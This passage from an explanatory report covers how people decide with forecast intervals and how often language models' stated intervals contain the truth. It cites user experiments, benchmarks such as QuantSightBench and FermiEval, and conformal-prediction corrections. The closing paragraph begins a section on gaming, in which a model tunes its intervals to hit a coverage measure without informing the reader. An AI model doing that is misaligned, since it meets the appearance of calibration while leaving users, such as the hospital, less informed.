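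The shares that students picked returned an average of 6.3% in the narrow group, 5.7% in the regular group and 4.9% in the wide group. These differences were not statistically significant. Returns varied so much within each group that the true advantage of narrow over wide intervals could plausibly be anything from slightly below zero to about 3.5 percentage points. We also can't use the returns to judge which format leads to better choices, because every student saw all four formats. The experiment is good evidence that people like 95% intervals, but not that they invest better with them.

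### Timing a bus journey

*Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (Fernandes, Walls and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment on how format affects choices, with 408 online workers in the United States. Each worker used one of ten versions of a bus app, which differed in format, and decided 40 times when to go to the stop. They earned coins for time spent somewhere pleasant before leaving and for time at their destination, and lost coins for waiting at the stop. The coins were converted into a bonus of roughly $1 to $2.40. After each decision, the program drew a random arrival time and showed the worker what had happened.

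One version of the app gave only the most likely arrival time. Three added a sentence saying the bus had a 60%, 85% or 99% chance of arriving at a certain time or later. The other six used charts. Fernandes and colleagues scored each decision by its average payoff, as a share of the best payoff available.

The best version was a chart with 50 dots, each standing for a 2% chance that the bus would come at that time. By the end, people who used it made decisions worth about 97% of the best possible payoff, 5 percentage points more than people who saw only a single time. People who read the 60% or 99% sentence did nearly as well as those who saw a similar chart with 20 dots. But those who read the 85% sentence barely improved over the 40 journeys and ended up doing about as well as people with no information about uncertainty.

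Oddly, the 85% level did much worse than the levels on both sides of it. Fernandes and colleagues point out that a sentence with one level gives only one point on the probability curve, and the best time to leave may be somewhere else. They also suggest that readers may treat 85% and 99% as the same "high chance", which would make them too confident in the 85% time. The 60% time was usually only one to three minutes before the most likely arrival, and its low probability may have encouraged people to leave a margin. These explanations came after the results, and each version had only about 40 users. Fernandes and colleagues don't expect 85% to be worse in general.

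The bus sentences are like telling a pharmacist, "There is a 90% chance that 1,256 doses will be enough." That suits a pharmacist whose cost ratio is 9 to 1, but a pharmacist whose ratio is 3 to 1 will pay about 16% more than necessary by ordering the same amount. The bus experiment suggests this is a real problem, because people didn't reliably work out the right adjustment themselves.

The experiment also gives reason to doubt that showing two intervals solves the problem. A chart that showed the 50% and 95% intervals together ranked above only the 85% sentence among the nine versions that included uncertainty. The gaps between neighbouring versions were small, but the pair of intervals clearly didn't help people as much as the dots did.

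### Deciding how much to produce

*Do forecasts expressed as prediction intervals improve production planning decisions?* (Goodwin, Onkal and Thomson, 2010) reports an experiment much closer to the hospital's problem. Participants decided how much of each product in a series to make for the following week. Making too little cost either twice or half as much per unit as making too much. Each participant received a point forecast, a 50% interval or a 95% interval.

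The intervals didn't improve the decisions. They also made people less likely to respond correctly to the difference in costs, even though that difference matters only when there is uncertainty.

One possible explanation is that the best order was not at either end of either interval. If a missing dose cost the hospital twice as much as a leftover one, the best order would be the two-thirds quantile, or 1,086 doses. That is about two-thirds of the way from the middle to the top of the 50% interval and about a fifth of the way from the middle to the top of the 95% interval, and few people could find either point by eye.

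Participants in this experiment also had little to gain from an interval. At 2 to 1, a hospital that ordered 1,000 doses would pay only about 10% more than necessary, while one that ordered the top of the 95% interval would pay 82% more. At the 9 to 1 ratio used earlier, ordering 1,000 doses would cost about $7,980 a month, compared with $3,510 for the best order. An interval could therefore be much more useful to a hospital than to the participants, provided the pharmacist knows how to turn it into an order.

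Goodwin and colleagues propose a simple rule for using intervals and find that it would give nearly optimal decisions with 85% intervals. To see how such a rule could work, suppose the pharmacist orders the amount two-thirds of the way up the range, because shortages account for two-thirds of the combined cost. The hospital's 85% interval is 712 to 1,288, so the order would be 1,096, ten doses more than the best order. The same method gives 1,045 with the 50% interval and 1,131 with the 95% interval. This is a practical argument for a level near 80%, but it depends on people following the rule.

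Scenarios may not help either. In *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal gave some participants descriptions of a product's possible prospects along with its past demand. These participants' production decisions were further from optimal than those of participants who saw only past demand. A vivid account of a bad month might similarly lead a pharmacist away from a sensible order.

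### Weather decisions

Research on weather is more encouraging. In *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, LeClerc (2014) reports laboratory experiments based on real weather and climate decisions. Non-experts consistently made better decisions when forecasts included uncertainty estimates, though the best way to express the uncertainty varied with the situation.

These results don't necessarily contradict the production experiment. Many weather decisions are yes-or-no choices about whether to take precautions, whereas the production planners had to use an interval to choose an amount, which is harder.

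Forecasts with ranges might also earn more trust. *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2011) suggests that a forecast may seem more correct when the weather falls within its range. If so, a hospital could come to trust an assistant because of its 95% intervals, even while wasting money by ordering the amount at the top of each one.

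Outside the laboratory, people sometimes ignore even the strongest warnings. LeClerc notes that about 40% of residents didn't follow mandatory evacuation orders as Hurricane Ike approached the Gulf Coast in 2008, despite warnings of "certain death". They may have had nowhere to go or no way to get there, which a better confidence level wouldn't have changed.

### Adding a best guess to a 95% interval

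The European Food Safety Authority's guidance recommends adding a central estimate to an interval. Kale, Kay and Hullman (2020), in *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions*, tested the effect of doing so on 622 online workers who managed imaginary sports teams. Each chart showed how many points a team might score with and without a new player. Without the player, the team had a 50% chance of winning an award worth $3.17 million in game money. Hiring the player cost $1 million, so it was worthwhile only if it raised the chance of winning by more than about 32 percentage points, to about 82%.

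Some workers saw 95% intervals, and others saw one of three more detailed displays. For half of the decisions, a line marked the mean of each distribution. When the distributions were wide, people hired too readily with every display. On average, they began hiring when the chance of winning was still 9.5 percentage points too low. Marking the means added about 2 points to this error, but this increase was statistically reliable only for the 95% intervals.

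Marking the means on those same wide 95% intervals made people's decisions worse, but it made their estimates of how much the player helped about 1.5 percentage points more accurate. Kale and colleagues also found that many people who estimated the player's effect poorly made good hiring decisions.

The participants' explanations suggest why. Of 112 people who saw intervals and described a usable strategy, 85 compared the positions of the two ranges, but only 11 said they considered the spread. A line in the middle of each range probably drew even more attention to position.

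This is only a weak argument against giving the hospital a median, because the effects were small and the task involved comparing two ranges, whereas the pharmacist has one. A more serious risk is that the pharmacist will order the median amount and ignore the interval.

### Officials who overlook the width

Experienced decision makers also neglect uncertainty. *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) reports experiments run with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. The experiments measured how policymakers, development staff and researchers changed their beliefs after seeing the results of studies of aid programmes. Participants responded more to good news than to bad news and were relatively insensitive to confidence intervals. *Variance neglect* (Vivalt), an account of the same research, describes this second bias as giving too little weight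 to an estimate's uncertainty.

A hospital manager with the same bias could make large mistakes. Suppose the manager expects to need 1,000 doses, with a standard deviation of 100, and an assistant, using separate information, forecasts 1,200. If the assistant's 95% interval is 1,100 to 1,300, the two sources together imply about 1,159 doses. If the interval is 800 to 1,600, they imply only 1,039, because the assistant's forecast should get much less weight. A manager who ignores the width will arrive at the same estimate in both cases.

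Officials do pay attention to research. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2020) worked with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities and found that mayors and other officials would pay their own money to learn the results of studies, and changed their beliefs when they did. Nakajima (2021) found that education policymakers in the United States prefer larger studies, which usually give more precise estimates. But officials who choose to read a study because it is large can still fail to adjust for its precision afterwards.

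Vivalt and Coville studied intervals around the average effects of programmes, so their results may not apply fully to intervals for a single future value. But the results still make it risky to assume that managers will treat a wide interval with more caution just because they have more experience than students. An assistant may need to say what the width implies, such as "This forecast is too uncertain to justify changing your usual order by much."

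### Uncertainty in advice from an AI

Information about the uncertainty of an AI system's advice seems to improve decisions a little, at least if it is accurate. *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 445 people answered questions such as whether a particular student would pass a class. Some had no AI advice, some saw an AI prediction, and some also saw how uncertain the prediction was. The prediction made people considerably more accurate, and showing its uncertainty added a smaller gain that was only just statistically significant.

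In a second experiment with 600 people, it made no detectable difference whether the AI's uncertainty appeared as a single probability or a range of probabilities, or whether the chart used a needle or dots. These participants were choosing between two answers, so a single probability gave them most of the information they needed. The display did matter in the bus experiment, where riders had to choose a time and the shape of the curve was more useful.

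In the first experiment, only 7 of the 148 people who saw information about uncertainty were more accurate than the AI, as were 2 of the 150 who saw only its prediction. Most people would have done at least as well by copying the AI's answers. But they had the same facts as the AI. A pharmacist may know something the assistant doesn't, such as that a ward is about to close, and could then make better use of a range.

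The larger problem is that Marusich and colleagues used the correct answers to make sure their uncertainty estimates were good, which an assistant forecasting next month's demand can't do.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested what happens when an AI's stated confidence is wrong. They asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs. Participants gave an answer, saw an AI's suggestion with a confidence percentage, and could then change their minds. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group:

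| AI's average stated confidence | How often people adopted its advice | Gain in people's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (correct) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points |

An error of ten percentage points in the AI's confidence, in either direction, therefore removed around 40% of the benefit. People rejected too much good advice when the AI's confidence was too low and accepted too much bad advice when it was too high. Only about a quarter of those with the overconfident AI noticed, and trust ratings didn't differ significantly among the three groups, so a company that measured only trust would have missed the problem.

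Telling people that an AI's confidence was miscalibrated didn't reliably help them make better decisions. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told another 126 people whether the AI's confidence was too high, too low or about right, and gave them feedback on its answers. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognized the miscalibration. People with the overconfident AI followed less bad advice, but they also rejected more good advice, and their final accuracy didn't improve significantly. They had lost trust in the AI's answers as well as in its confidence, although the answers were as good as before.

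These percentages were the chances that a suggestion was right, so the losses might be different for numerical ranges. But an assistant whose "80%" intervals contain the truth 70% of the time makes an error of the same size. A warning that it is "sometimes overconfident" may lead a hospital to ignore forecasts that are still useful.

### Several forecasts at once

A manager who doubts one assistant can ask two more and may get three different answers, but decision makers don't always want more forecasts. LeClerc quotes a major general in the US Army Corps of Engineers who told atmospheric scientists that having 61 models of a storm's path wasn't helpful, and asked for "less data and more decision-level information".

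Sarma, Hedayati and Kay (2025), in *More Forecasts, More (Decision) Problems*, studied how people combine forecasts that disagree. Participants decided whether to send blankets to alpacas in Peru. Blankets cost $1,000 a night, and failing to send them on a freezing night cost $5,000, so it was worth sending them when the chance of freezing was at least 20%. With a single forecast, the average participant sent them only once the chance reached about 31%.

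That result matters for directional probabilities because the participants could read the chance of freezing from a chart, and had passed a test on reading such charts, but still waited too long. The best threshold for opening the hospital's overflow clinic is 10%. If the manager also used a threshold about 1.5 times the best one, the clinic would open only when the chance was above roughly 15%, which is barely below the forecast of 16%. An assistant can reduce this risk by giving the threshold with the probability: "The chance is 16%, and opening the clinic is cheaper on average whenever it is above 10%."

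When participants saw seven evenly spread forecasts, they gave about three-quarters of the weight to the worst one and a quarter to the best. Suppose the forecasts put the chance of freezing at 7%, 10%, 17%, 24%, 30%, 41% and 50%. Their average is about 26%, but people who weighted them this way would act as if the chance were 39%. Showing only the outer limits instead of all seven forecasts made little difference.

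This caution may be reasonable. When nobody knows which forecast to trust, some decision theorists recommend preparing for the worst one, while others would average them. But participants were less cautious when the worst forecast was an outlier. In a second experiment, 19 forecasts clustered at one end of the range and one sat at the other. Most people followed the cluster, and many seem to have ignored the outlier even when it was the most alarming forecast.

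A hospital manager who asks several assistants could make the same mistake. If two of them forecast a need for about 1,000 doses and a third forecasts 1,400, the manager may dismiss the third forecast as an error. But the two that agree may have used the same data, which would make their agreement weak evidence.

### From these experiments to a hospital

The people in these experiments had much less at stake than a hospital does. Fernandes and colleagues paid bonuses of a few dollars at most, and Önkal and Bolger's students took part for course credit. Kale and colleagues acknowledge that small bonuses may not capture how people respond when lives or millions of dollars are at risk. A manager would presumably take more care when ordering medicine, but care doesn't guarantee a better choice. At least 23 of Sarma and colleagues' participants said they had been cautious because they didn't want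 alpacas to die. One of them described sending blankets only at a 40% chance of freezing as the "most conservative and safe choice", although a 20% threshold minimized average cost.

The bus riders also had more practice, making 40 decisions in about ten minutes and seeing the result of each one. A hospital that orders once a month would need more than three years to get as much feedback, so the riders' final scores probably make the formats look more useful than they would be to a new user.

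Most of the formats were also charts, and people can make different mistakes with charts than with sentences. The bus sentences are the closest match to a chatbot's answer, but each gave one time and one probability, so they can't show whether a manager would place better orders after reading "744 to 1,256, with 80% confidence" than after reading the 50% or 95% interval. None of the experiments above compared those three levels or tested sentences in which a language model gave a numerical range.

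Managers using a chatbot also have an advantage over these participants, who had to turn the forecast into a decision by themselves. An assistant that has the two prices can recommend an order, but only if the pharmacist thinks to ask or the assistant offers. Otherwise, the pharmacist is in much the same position as the production planners whose intervals didn't help them.

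## Whether AI models' intervals contain the truth as often as stated

A pharmacist who correctly reads "744 to 1,256, with 80% confidence" and orders 1,256 doses can still run short more often than the stated confidence implies if the model is overconfident. Several research teams have checked language models' intervals against the truth, and in every study described below, the intervals contained the truth less often than stated.

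### Forecasts of events in the news

QuantSightBench is the closest of these tests to the hospital's problem, because most of its questions are about the future. Qin and Andriushchenko took 1,000 questions from news articles, with answers due between September 2025 and January 2026. One question was how far silver demand would exceed supply in 2025. The models' training data ended before September 2025, and each model could search about 320,000 earlier news articles before giving a 90% interval.

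None of the eleven models reached 90% coverage. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest with 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 with 76.4% and GPT-5.4 with 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 came last with 61.5%. With 1,000 questions, luck could explain a shortfall of two or three points, but not Gemini's shortfall of about eleven. Newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally did better than their predecessors.

Suppose the hospital's model gives the correct average of 1,000 doses but is as overconfident as Gemini 3.1 Pro was. It would put the standard deviation at about 153 doses instead of 200, and the 90% quantile at 1,196 instead of 1,256. A pharmacist who ordered 1,196 doses would run short in 16% of months instead of 10%. If a missing dose is nine times as bad as a leftover one, this adds only about 5% to the hospital's costs. With a model as overconfident as DeepSeek v3.2, the pharmacist would order 1,135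 doses and run short in a quarter of all months, and the hospital's costs would be 23% higher than necessary. Overconfidence adds more to costs when shortages are worse. If a missing dose were 39 times as bad as a leftover one, even Gemini's level of overconfidence would add about 14%.

The main figures may make the models look better than they are, because some of the questions didn't really require forecasting. Two of the three example questions in the paper are about the death toll of an air crash in June 2025 and the size of a climate finance commitment that governments agreed to in 2024. A model could have found both numbers in old news articles.

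Coverage also varied with the question. Across all the models, it was about 86% when a model stopped after one round of searching and about 65% when it took five, probably because models searched longer on harder questions. Most models had coverage above 80% when the answer was between 1 and 10, but below 65% when it was over 100,000. A "90%" interval for a city's population therefore deserves less trust than one for the number of goals a team will score.

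### Estimates of unpublished statistics

In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models 400 questions about health, personality, salaries and jobs, and requested 95% intervals. The intervals contained the truth between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and how long it reasoned.

These questions were about existing facts, but the researchers had calculated the answers from raw survey data, so the answers were unlikely to be in a model's training data. In the main experiment, the models also had no search tool. Both studies tested Claude Opus 4.5. In the Zagreb study, its 95% intervals contained the truth about 43% of the time. When Qin and Andriushchenko gave it some background on each question, its 90% intervals contained the truth 65% to 73% of the time. Coverage therefore depends heavily on what people ask, so a company can't describe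 a model's calibration with one number.

The wording of the questions may have made the Zagreb results worse. One question asked for the percentage of Germans who are "extremely high in Conscientiousness", with "a 95% confidence interval". In a survey report, that phrase usually means the sampling error around a measured percentage, which is only a few percentage points if 500 people answered. A model that copied this convention would give a narrow range even if it was mostly guessing. The same confusion could lead an assistant to give the hospital an interval for average demand. The question also didn't say what score counts as "extremely high".

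But wording can't explain all the errors, since many of the best guesses were also far off. On questions about percentages in a US health survey, the models' median guess was 18%, while the median true answer was 40%. Intervals centred on such low guesses would have to be very wide to contain the truth.

In an earlier test, *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) had six models estimate 178 similar statistics, such as the average weight of American adults with a particular set of health conditions. The models gave a whole probability curve for each statistic, which avoids the phrase "confidence interval". Their curves were about as good as ones calculated from five random members of the group in question, and a model's confidence was only weakly related to its accuracy.

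This suggests that the hospital's assistant should rely mainly on the hospital's own records, because three years of monthly figures should be much more informative than a model's general knowledge of hospitals. That knowledge can still help when records are scarce. When Renda and colleagues combined one model's curves with five real observations, the combination did better than the observations alone about 70% of the time.

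### What happens when users ask for a higher level

Qin and Andriushchenko also asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro for 80%, 90% and 95% intervals. All three models gave wider intervals at higher confidence levels, but they didn't widen them enough, and the share of intervals containing the truth fell further below the stated level as that level rose.

The models' coverage fell further below the stated level at 95% than at 80%. This suggests that they either widened their intervals too little between the two levels or made more very large errors than a normal distribution would produce. If they had only underestimated the standard deviation, the shortfall would have been smaller at 95%. With the same error as the hospital's first overconfident model, for example, coverage would be about 13 points too low at 80% but only 8 points too low at 95%.

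Small models seem to respond even less to the requested level. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) created FermiEval, a set of rough estimation problems, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania, with powers of ten as answers. When asked for 90%, 95% and 99% intervals, GPT-4o-mini gave intervals that contained the right power 63%, 59% and 64% of the time, respectively. Across the small models tested, 99% intervals contained the truth about 65% of the time.

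To explain this, Epstein and colleagues propose that a model sees its own uncertainty through a "perception tunnel". Suppose a model has worked out the hospital's demand curve but, each time it answers, can use only a stretch of the curve that holds 65% of the probability. One time, the stretch might run from the 10% quantile to the 75% quantile, which is 744 to 1,135 doses. If the user requests a 90% interval, the model cuts 5% of the stretch's probability from each end and answers "777 to 1,115", a range that has only a 59% chance of containing demand. Even if the user requests a 99.9% interval, that chance can't exceed 65%, which would explain why coverage stops rising.

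If the stretch lands in a random place each time, the theory also implies a remedy, which is to ask the same question many times and combine the answers. For a 90% interval, the combined range would run from the 5% quantile of the lower ends to the 95% quantile of the upper ends. Epstein and colleagues prove that this recovers the model's full curve if their assumptions hold.

A model's range may not vary that much when the question is repeated. In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026), models repeatedly forecast whether cancer trials would be completed, and their forecasts for the same trial typically varied by only about 2 percentage points. Those models were larger and were answering yes-or-no questions, so this isn't a direct test. But if a model makes the same mistake every time, repeating the question won't help.

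GPT-4o-mini's output probabilities contained some information about its uncertainty that its stated intervals left out. Epstein and colleagues collected the whole numbers with the highest probability of starting its answer, adding numbers until their combined probability reached the requested level. These sets contained the truth 85% of the time at the 90% level and 90% of the time at the 99% level. The method suits FermiEval because each answer is a small whole number. It would be much harder to use for an answer such as "1,256 doses", and many companies don't reveal enough of these probabilities.

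### People also ignore the level

People make a similar mistake. Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken, in *Better Sure than Safe?*, asked 105 computer science students how long a programming task would take them. Each student gave a best estimate and a range at one of four levels. The table shows the median width of the ranges, as a multiple of the best estimate. The last column shows how wide they should have been if the 50% ranges were right and the errors followed a normal curve:

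| Requested level | Median width | Width needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 75% | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| 99% | 0.7 | 3.1 |

The students who were supposed to be 99% sure gave ranges no wider than those who were supposed to be 50% sure. Jørgensen and colleagues warn that each student saw only one level, and that people asked for both would probably make the 99% range wider.

Professionals did hardly any better. In *The Ignorance of Confidence Levels in Minimum-Maximum Software Development Effort Intervals*, Jørgensen paid 62 software developers their normal rates to estimate a project. Their 98% ranges had a median width of 0.44 times the estimate, compared with 0.40 for the 80% ranges. Past projects suggest the 98% ranges should have been about two and a half times as wide.

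Jørgensen concludes that the developers were ignoring the confidence level, which is different from being overconfident. *When 90% confidence intervals are 50% certain* (Teigen and Jørgensen, 2005) gives good evidence for this. People who gave 90% intervals for general knowledge questions sometimes said afterwards that the chance those intervals were right was 50% or less, so they were more realistic about their ranges than the "90%" label suggested.

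Ranges that stay the same width whatever the confidence level can look well calibrated at one level and badly calibrated at another. Teigen and Jørgensen found much less overconfidence with 50% intervals than with 90% intervals. Teigen describes a later study in which people's ranges were too narrow when they were asked to be 90% sure, but not when they were asked to be 60% or 30% sure. Önkal and Bolger's students fit the same pattern, as they were well calibrated at 50% but overconfident at 95%.

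### Whether models should give 50% intervals

If models behave like people, an assistant could seem honest simply by labelling its usual range "50%". The studies of models provide little evidence about this, because Hobor and colleagues requested only 95% intervals, and the lowest level was 90% in FermiEval and 80% in QuantSightBench.

The two explanations for overconfidence also make opposite predictions at the 50% level. If a small model's ranges contain the truth about 62% of the time whatever level is requested, its 50% intervals will be slightly too wide. But if its ranges are based on only 65% of its probability curve, its 50% intervals will cover half of that and contain the truth about 33% of the time. Running FermiEval again at the 50% level would be an easy way to find out which explanation is more accurate.

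When Qin and Andriushchenko removed "90%" from their instructions, the share of GPT-5.4's ranges that contained the true value fell from 75.3% to 68.2%, and the share for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 73.6% to 67.0%. So on these questions, when no level was requested, the models' ranges contained the true value about two-thirds of the time. An assistant that called those ranges "likely", which the IPCC defines as at least a 66% chance, would have been about right.

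Labeling AI models' ranges "50%" or "likely" would badly mislead readers on other subjects. In *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh, Kurapath and Melkote (2026) asked eight models to predict how well certain statistical algorithms would perform, also without specifying a confidence level. The models' ranges contained the true average result only 16% of the time. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 39%, about the same as random ranges. Comparing them on coverage alone is harsh, though, because random ranges can be so wide that they are useless.

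A 50% interval can therefore be miscalibrated, though it is less likely to be badly miscalibrated than a 95% one. It also omits the high levels of demand that a hospital most needs to know about when shortages are expensive. Together, these points are a stronger reason to avoid 95% intervals than to use 50% ones. An 80% interval is easier for a model to calibrate than a 95% one, and its upper end is still useful for ordering.

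### Longer reasoning and newer models

Studies disagree about whether models give better intervals when they spend more time reasoning before they answer. In QuantSightBench, raising reasoning effort from low to high increased coverage from 65% to 73% for Claude Opus 4.5, from 70% to 73% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from 63% to 65% for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.1 had its highest coverage, 78%, at medium effort. Hobor and colleagues found that higher effort made intervals relatively wider but had no consistent effect on coverage.

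The questions may explain some of this difference. Qin and Andriushchenko gave the models background information to reason about in this test. In the Zagreb study, a model that didn't know a statistic could only guess, however long it reasoned. The Zagreb comparison was also uneven because models answered different numbers of questions at each effort level. Gemini 3 Pro gave no usable answer to 21.5% of the questions at low effort but answered all of them at high effort. If it skipped the hard ones at low effort, its low-effort results would look better than they should.

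The studies' results also differ on whether searching helps. Access to news articles helped the weaker models in QuantSightBench a lot and the stronger ones a little. In a small Zagreb experiment, web search more than doubled the typical error of Claude Sonnet 4.5. A search for an unpublished statistic may turn up a similar published one, which the model then uses as the answer. The hospital's assistant would face the same risk if it searched for national demand instead of reading the hospital's records.

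Newer models are better at many things, but their intervals may not have improved as much. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tested how well models analyse invented datasets, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra got 96% of the tasks with discrete answers right, far more than any other model. On a measure of numerical error that also penalizes bad intervals, where lower is better, Astra scored 0.51, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 0.50 and the open-weight GLM 5.3 scored 0.45. Astra's score varied so much between runs that these differences mean little, but there is no sign of the large lead it had on the discrete tasks. The measure also mixes intervals with single numbers, so we can't use it to work out how often Astra's intervals contained the truth.

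### Yes-or-no forecasts

Models do much better when they only have to give the probability of an event. ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* estimated that AI would catch up in November 2026. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were already statistically level with the superforecasters in July.

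ForecastBench scores forecasts by the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. This rewards knowledge as well as calibration, so a good score doesn't prove that a system's 80% forecasts come true 80% of the time. But a badly overconfident system would be unlikely to match superforecasters' scores.

There are some doubts about the comparison. The superforecasters last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would do on newer questions. The systems could also use other people's forecasts for about half the benchmark's question types. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that no entrant clearly beat the market price supplied with questions from prediction markets. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the benchmark's questions are unlike the new and unusual problems that decision makers bring to forecasters. Good Judgment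 sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objection is relevant to an assistant, which often has to answer questions for which no market exists.

Models can forecast well without a market price. In the cancer trial study, 75% of the trials were completed, and the average forecasts ranged from 66% for Claude to 71% for GPT-5.5. These forecasts were slightly too pessimistic, but their error was much smaller than that of the intervals in the Zagreb study. DeepSeek was an exception, answering exactly 0% or 100% for 85% of the trials. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, but the forecasts from Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini were also clearly more accurate than always giving the overall completion rate.

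Yes-or-no questions may be easier than intervals because the user supplies the threshold. A model asked "Will demand exceed 1,200?" has to judge one event. To give an 80% interval, it has to find one number that demand has a 10% chance of falling below and another that demand has a 10% chance of exceeding. People gave wider ranges when Teigen and Jørgensen split the task into separate "more than" and "less than" questions. An assistant could similarly draft an interval and then estimate how likely demand is to exceed the upper bound. If the estimate is 20% for an 80% interval, the assistant should widen the interval.

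Overconfident intervals aren't inevitable either. In early 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus compared a team of ten top AI systems with ten professional forecasters. The AI team did slightly worse on 63 yes-or-no questions but slightly better on 21 numerical ones, where forecasters gave whole probability curves. A year earlier, it had been far behind on numerical questions. The sample is small, the scores don't show how often intervals contained the truth, and these systems did much more than answer a single prompt.

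The team averaged its members' curves to forecast each numerical question, which is a simple way to reduce overconfidence. Suppose three models forecast average demand of 850, 1,000 and 1,150 doses, each with a standard deviation of 100. The average of their curves has a standard deviation of about 158, because it includes the disagreement between the models.

### Widening intervals by past errors

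Another way to correct overconfident intervals is to measure how far past ones missed and widen new ones accordingly. Statisticians call this conformal prediction. It can be applied to any model without retraining it or knowing why it is overconfident.

Suppose the hospital has nine months of "80%" intervals from its assistant. For each month, it works out how far demand fell outside the interval. If demand was inside, the distance to the nearest end counts as a negative number:

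| Month | "80%" interval | Demand | Distance outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 850 to 1,150 | 1,020 | −130 |
| 2 | 870 to 1,170 | 1,240 | 70 |
| 3 | 820 to 1,120 | 790 | 30 |
| 4 | 860 to 1,160 | 1,080 | −80 |
| 5 | 840 to 1,140 | 1,250 | 110 |
| 6 | 850 to 1,150 | 900 | −50 |
| 7 | 880 to 1,180 | 1,150 | −30 |
| 8 | 830 to 1,130 | 680 | 150 |
| 9 | 850 to 1,150 | 1,160 | 10 |

Only four of the nine intervals contained the truth. To fix this, the hospital sorts the distances from smallest to largest: −130, −80, −50, −30, 10, 30, 70, 110, 150. It then multiplies the confidence level it wants by one more than the number of months, rounding up if necessary. This gives 0.8 × 10 = 8, so it takes the eighth distance, 110, and moves both ends of the next interval outwards by 110 doses. If the assistant gives 850 to 1,150 for the tenth month, the hospital uses 740 to 1,260.

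This works because, if the tenth month is like the other nine, its distance is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth. There is therefore an 80% chance that it is no larger than the eighth distance on the list, and so that the wider interval contains demand.

The method needs more past cases for higher confidence levels. A 95% interval would use the hospital's tenth-smallest distance, but the hospital has only nine. The minimum is 4 cases for an 80% interval, 9 for 90%, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. Hobor and colleagues recommend at least 15 cases for each model and subject, but with 15, even the largest distance guarantees only about 94% coverage.

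Even with enough cases to do the calculation, a short record can give a poor correction. The 80% guarantee is an average over all the nine-month records the hospital might have had. About one in ten of those records would produce intervals that contain the truth less than 57% or more than 96% of the time. With 36-month records, those limits are about 70% and 91%.

Conformal prediction brought the coverage of language models' intervals close to the target in both studies that tried it, FermiEval and the Zagreb study, though in the latter only for most of the models and subjects. But the intervals had to become much wider. Hobor and colleagues multiplied widths instead of adding a fixed amount, which makes sense when some answers are percentages and others are salaries. They report that the intervals had to grow by a factor of two to five. By their formula, the factor was four to ten, because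 they added the multiplied width on both sides of the estimate. At a factor of four, an interval of 900 to 1,100 doses would become 600 to 1,400.

### When new questions don't resemble old ones

The 80% guarantee depends on the new case being like the old ones. More precisely, the cases must be exchangeable, which means that shuffling their order wouldn't change how probable they are. Both studies met this condition by design, because they worked out the correction on some questions from a set and tested it on others from the same set. An older method, from Jørgensen and Sjøberg's *An Effort Prediction Interval Approach Based on the Empirical Distribution*, makes a similar assumption when it bases intervals for new software projects on the accuracy of earlier estimates.

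This approach suits weather forecasting well because the forecaster soon learns what happened and can keep adjusting the intervals. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) applies the approach to repeated forecasts of the same quantity at the same place, such as the temperature at one point on a map. The hospital's monthly forecast is fairly similar, although nine ordinary months would provide little information about demand during an epidemic.

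Correcting intervals is much harder for an assistant that answers any question. One user may ask about doses and the next about Montréal's population in 2027, and the company may never learn either answer. If the company calculated one correction from all past questions, coverage could be right on average while the intervals stayed too narrow for hard questions and became too wide for easy ones. In QuantSightBench, coverage differed by about 20 percentage points between questions that took one round of searching and those that took five. Separate corrections for each subject would help, but each would need its own record of past answers, and some questions don't fit any subject.

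The model can change as well. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tests a correction calculated for one configuration of a model on another configuration. The task was multiple choice, so the method produced a set of possible answers instead of an interval. Coverage was within two points of the 70% target when the configurations matched, but 15 to 22 points too low on average when they differed. A company that updates its assistant would therefore have to measure the errors again, and for forecasts about next year it would have to wait a year for the answers.

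A pharmacist who asks for the same forecast every month can record the assistant's past intervals and the actual demand in a spreadsheet, then use them to correct new intervals better than the company's general correction does. Someone who asks only once about Montréal has no such record, so the assistant could at least add what tests have shown: "I would call this a 90% interval, but on similar questions my 90% intervals have been right about 75% of the time."

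## How each format can be gamed

Gaming here means doing well on a measure without informing the reader. It can happen without intent, because training reinforces whatever raises the measure. Adjusting a model's intervals until 90% of them contain the truth adds no information about demand, so a model can have perfect coverage and still be useless to the hospital.

### Coverage without information

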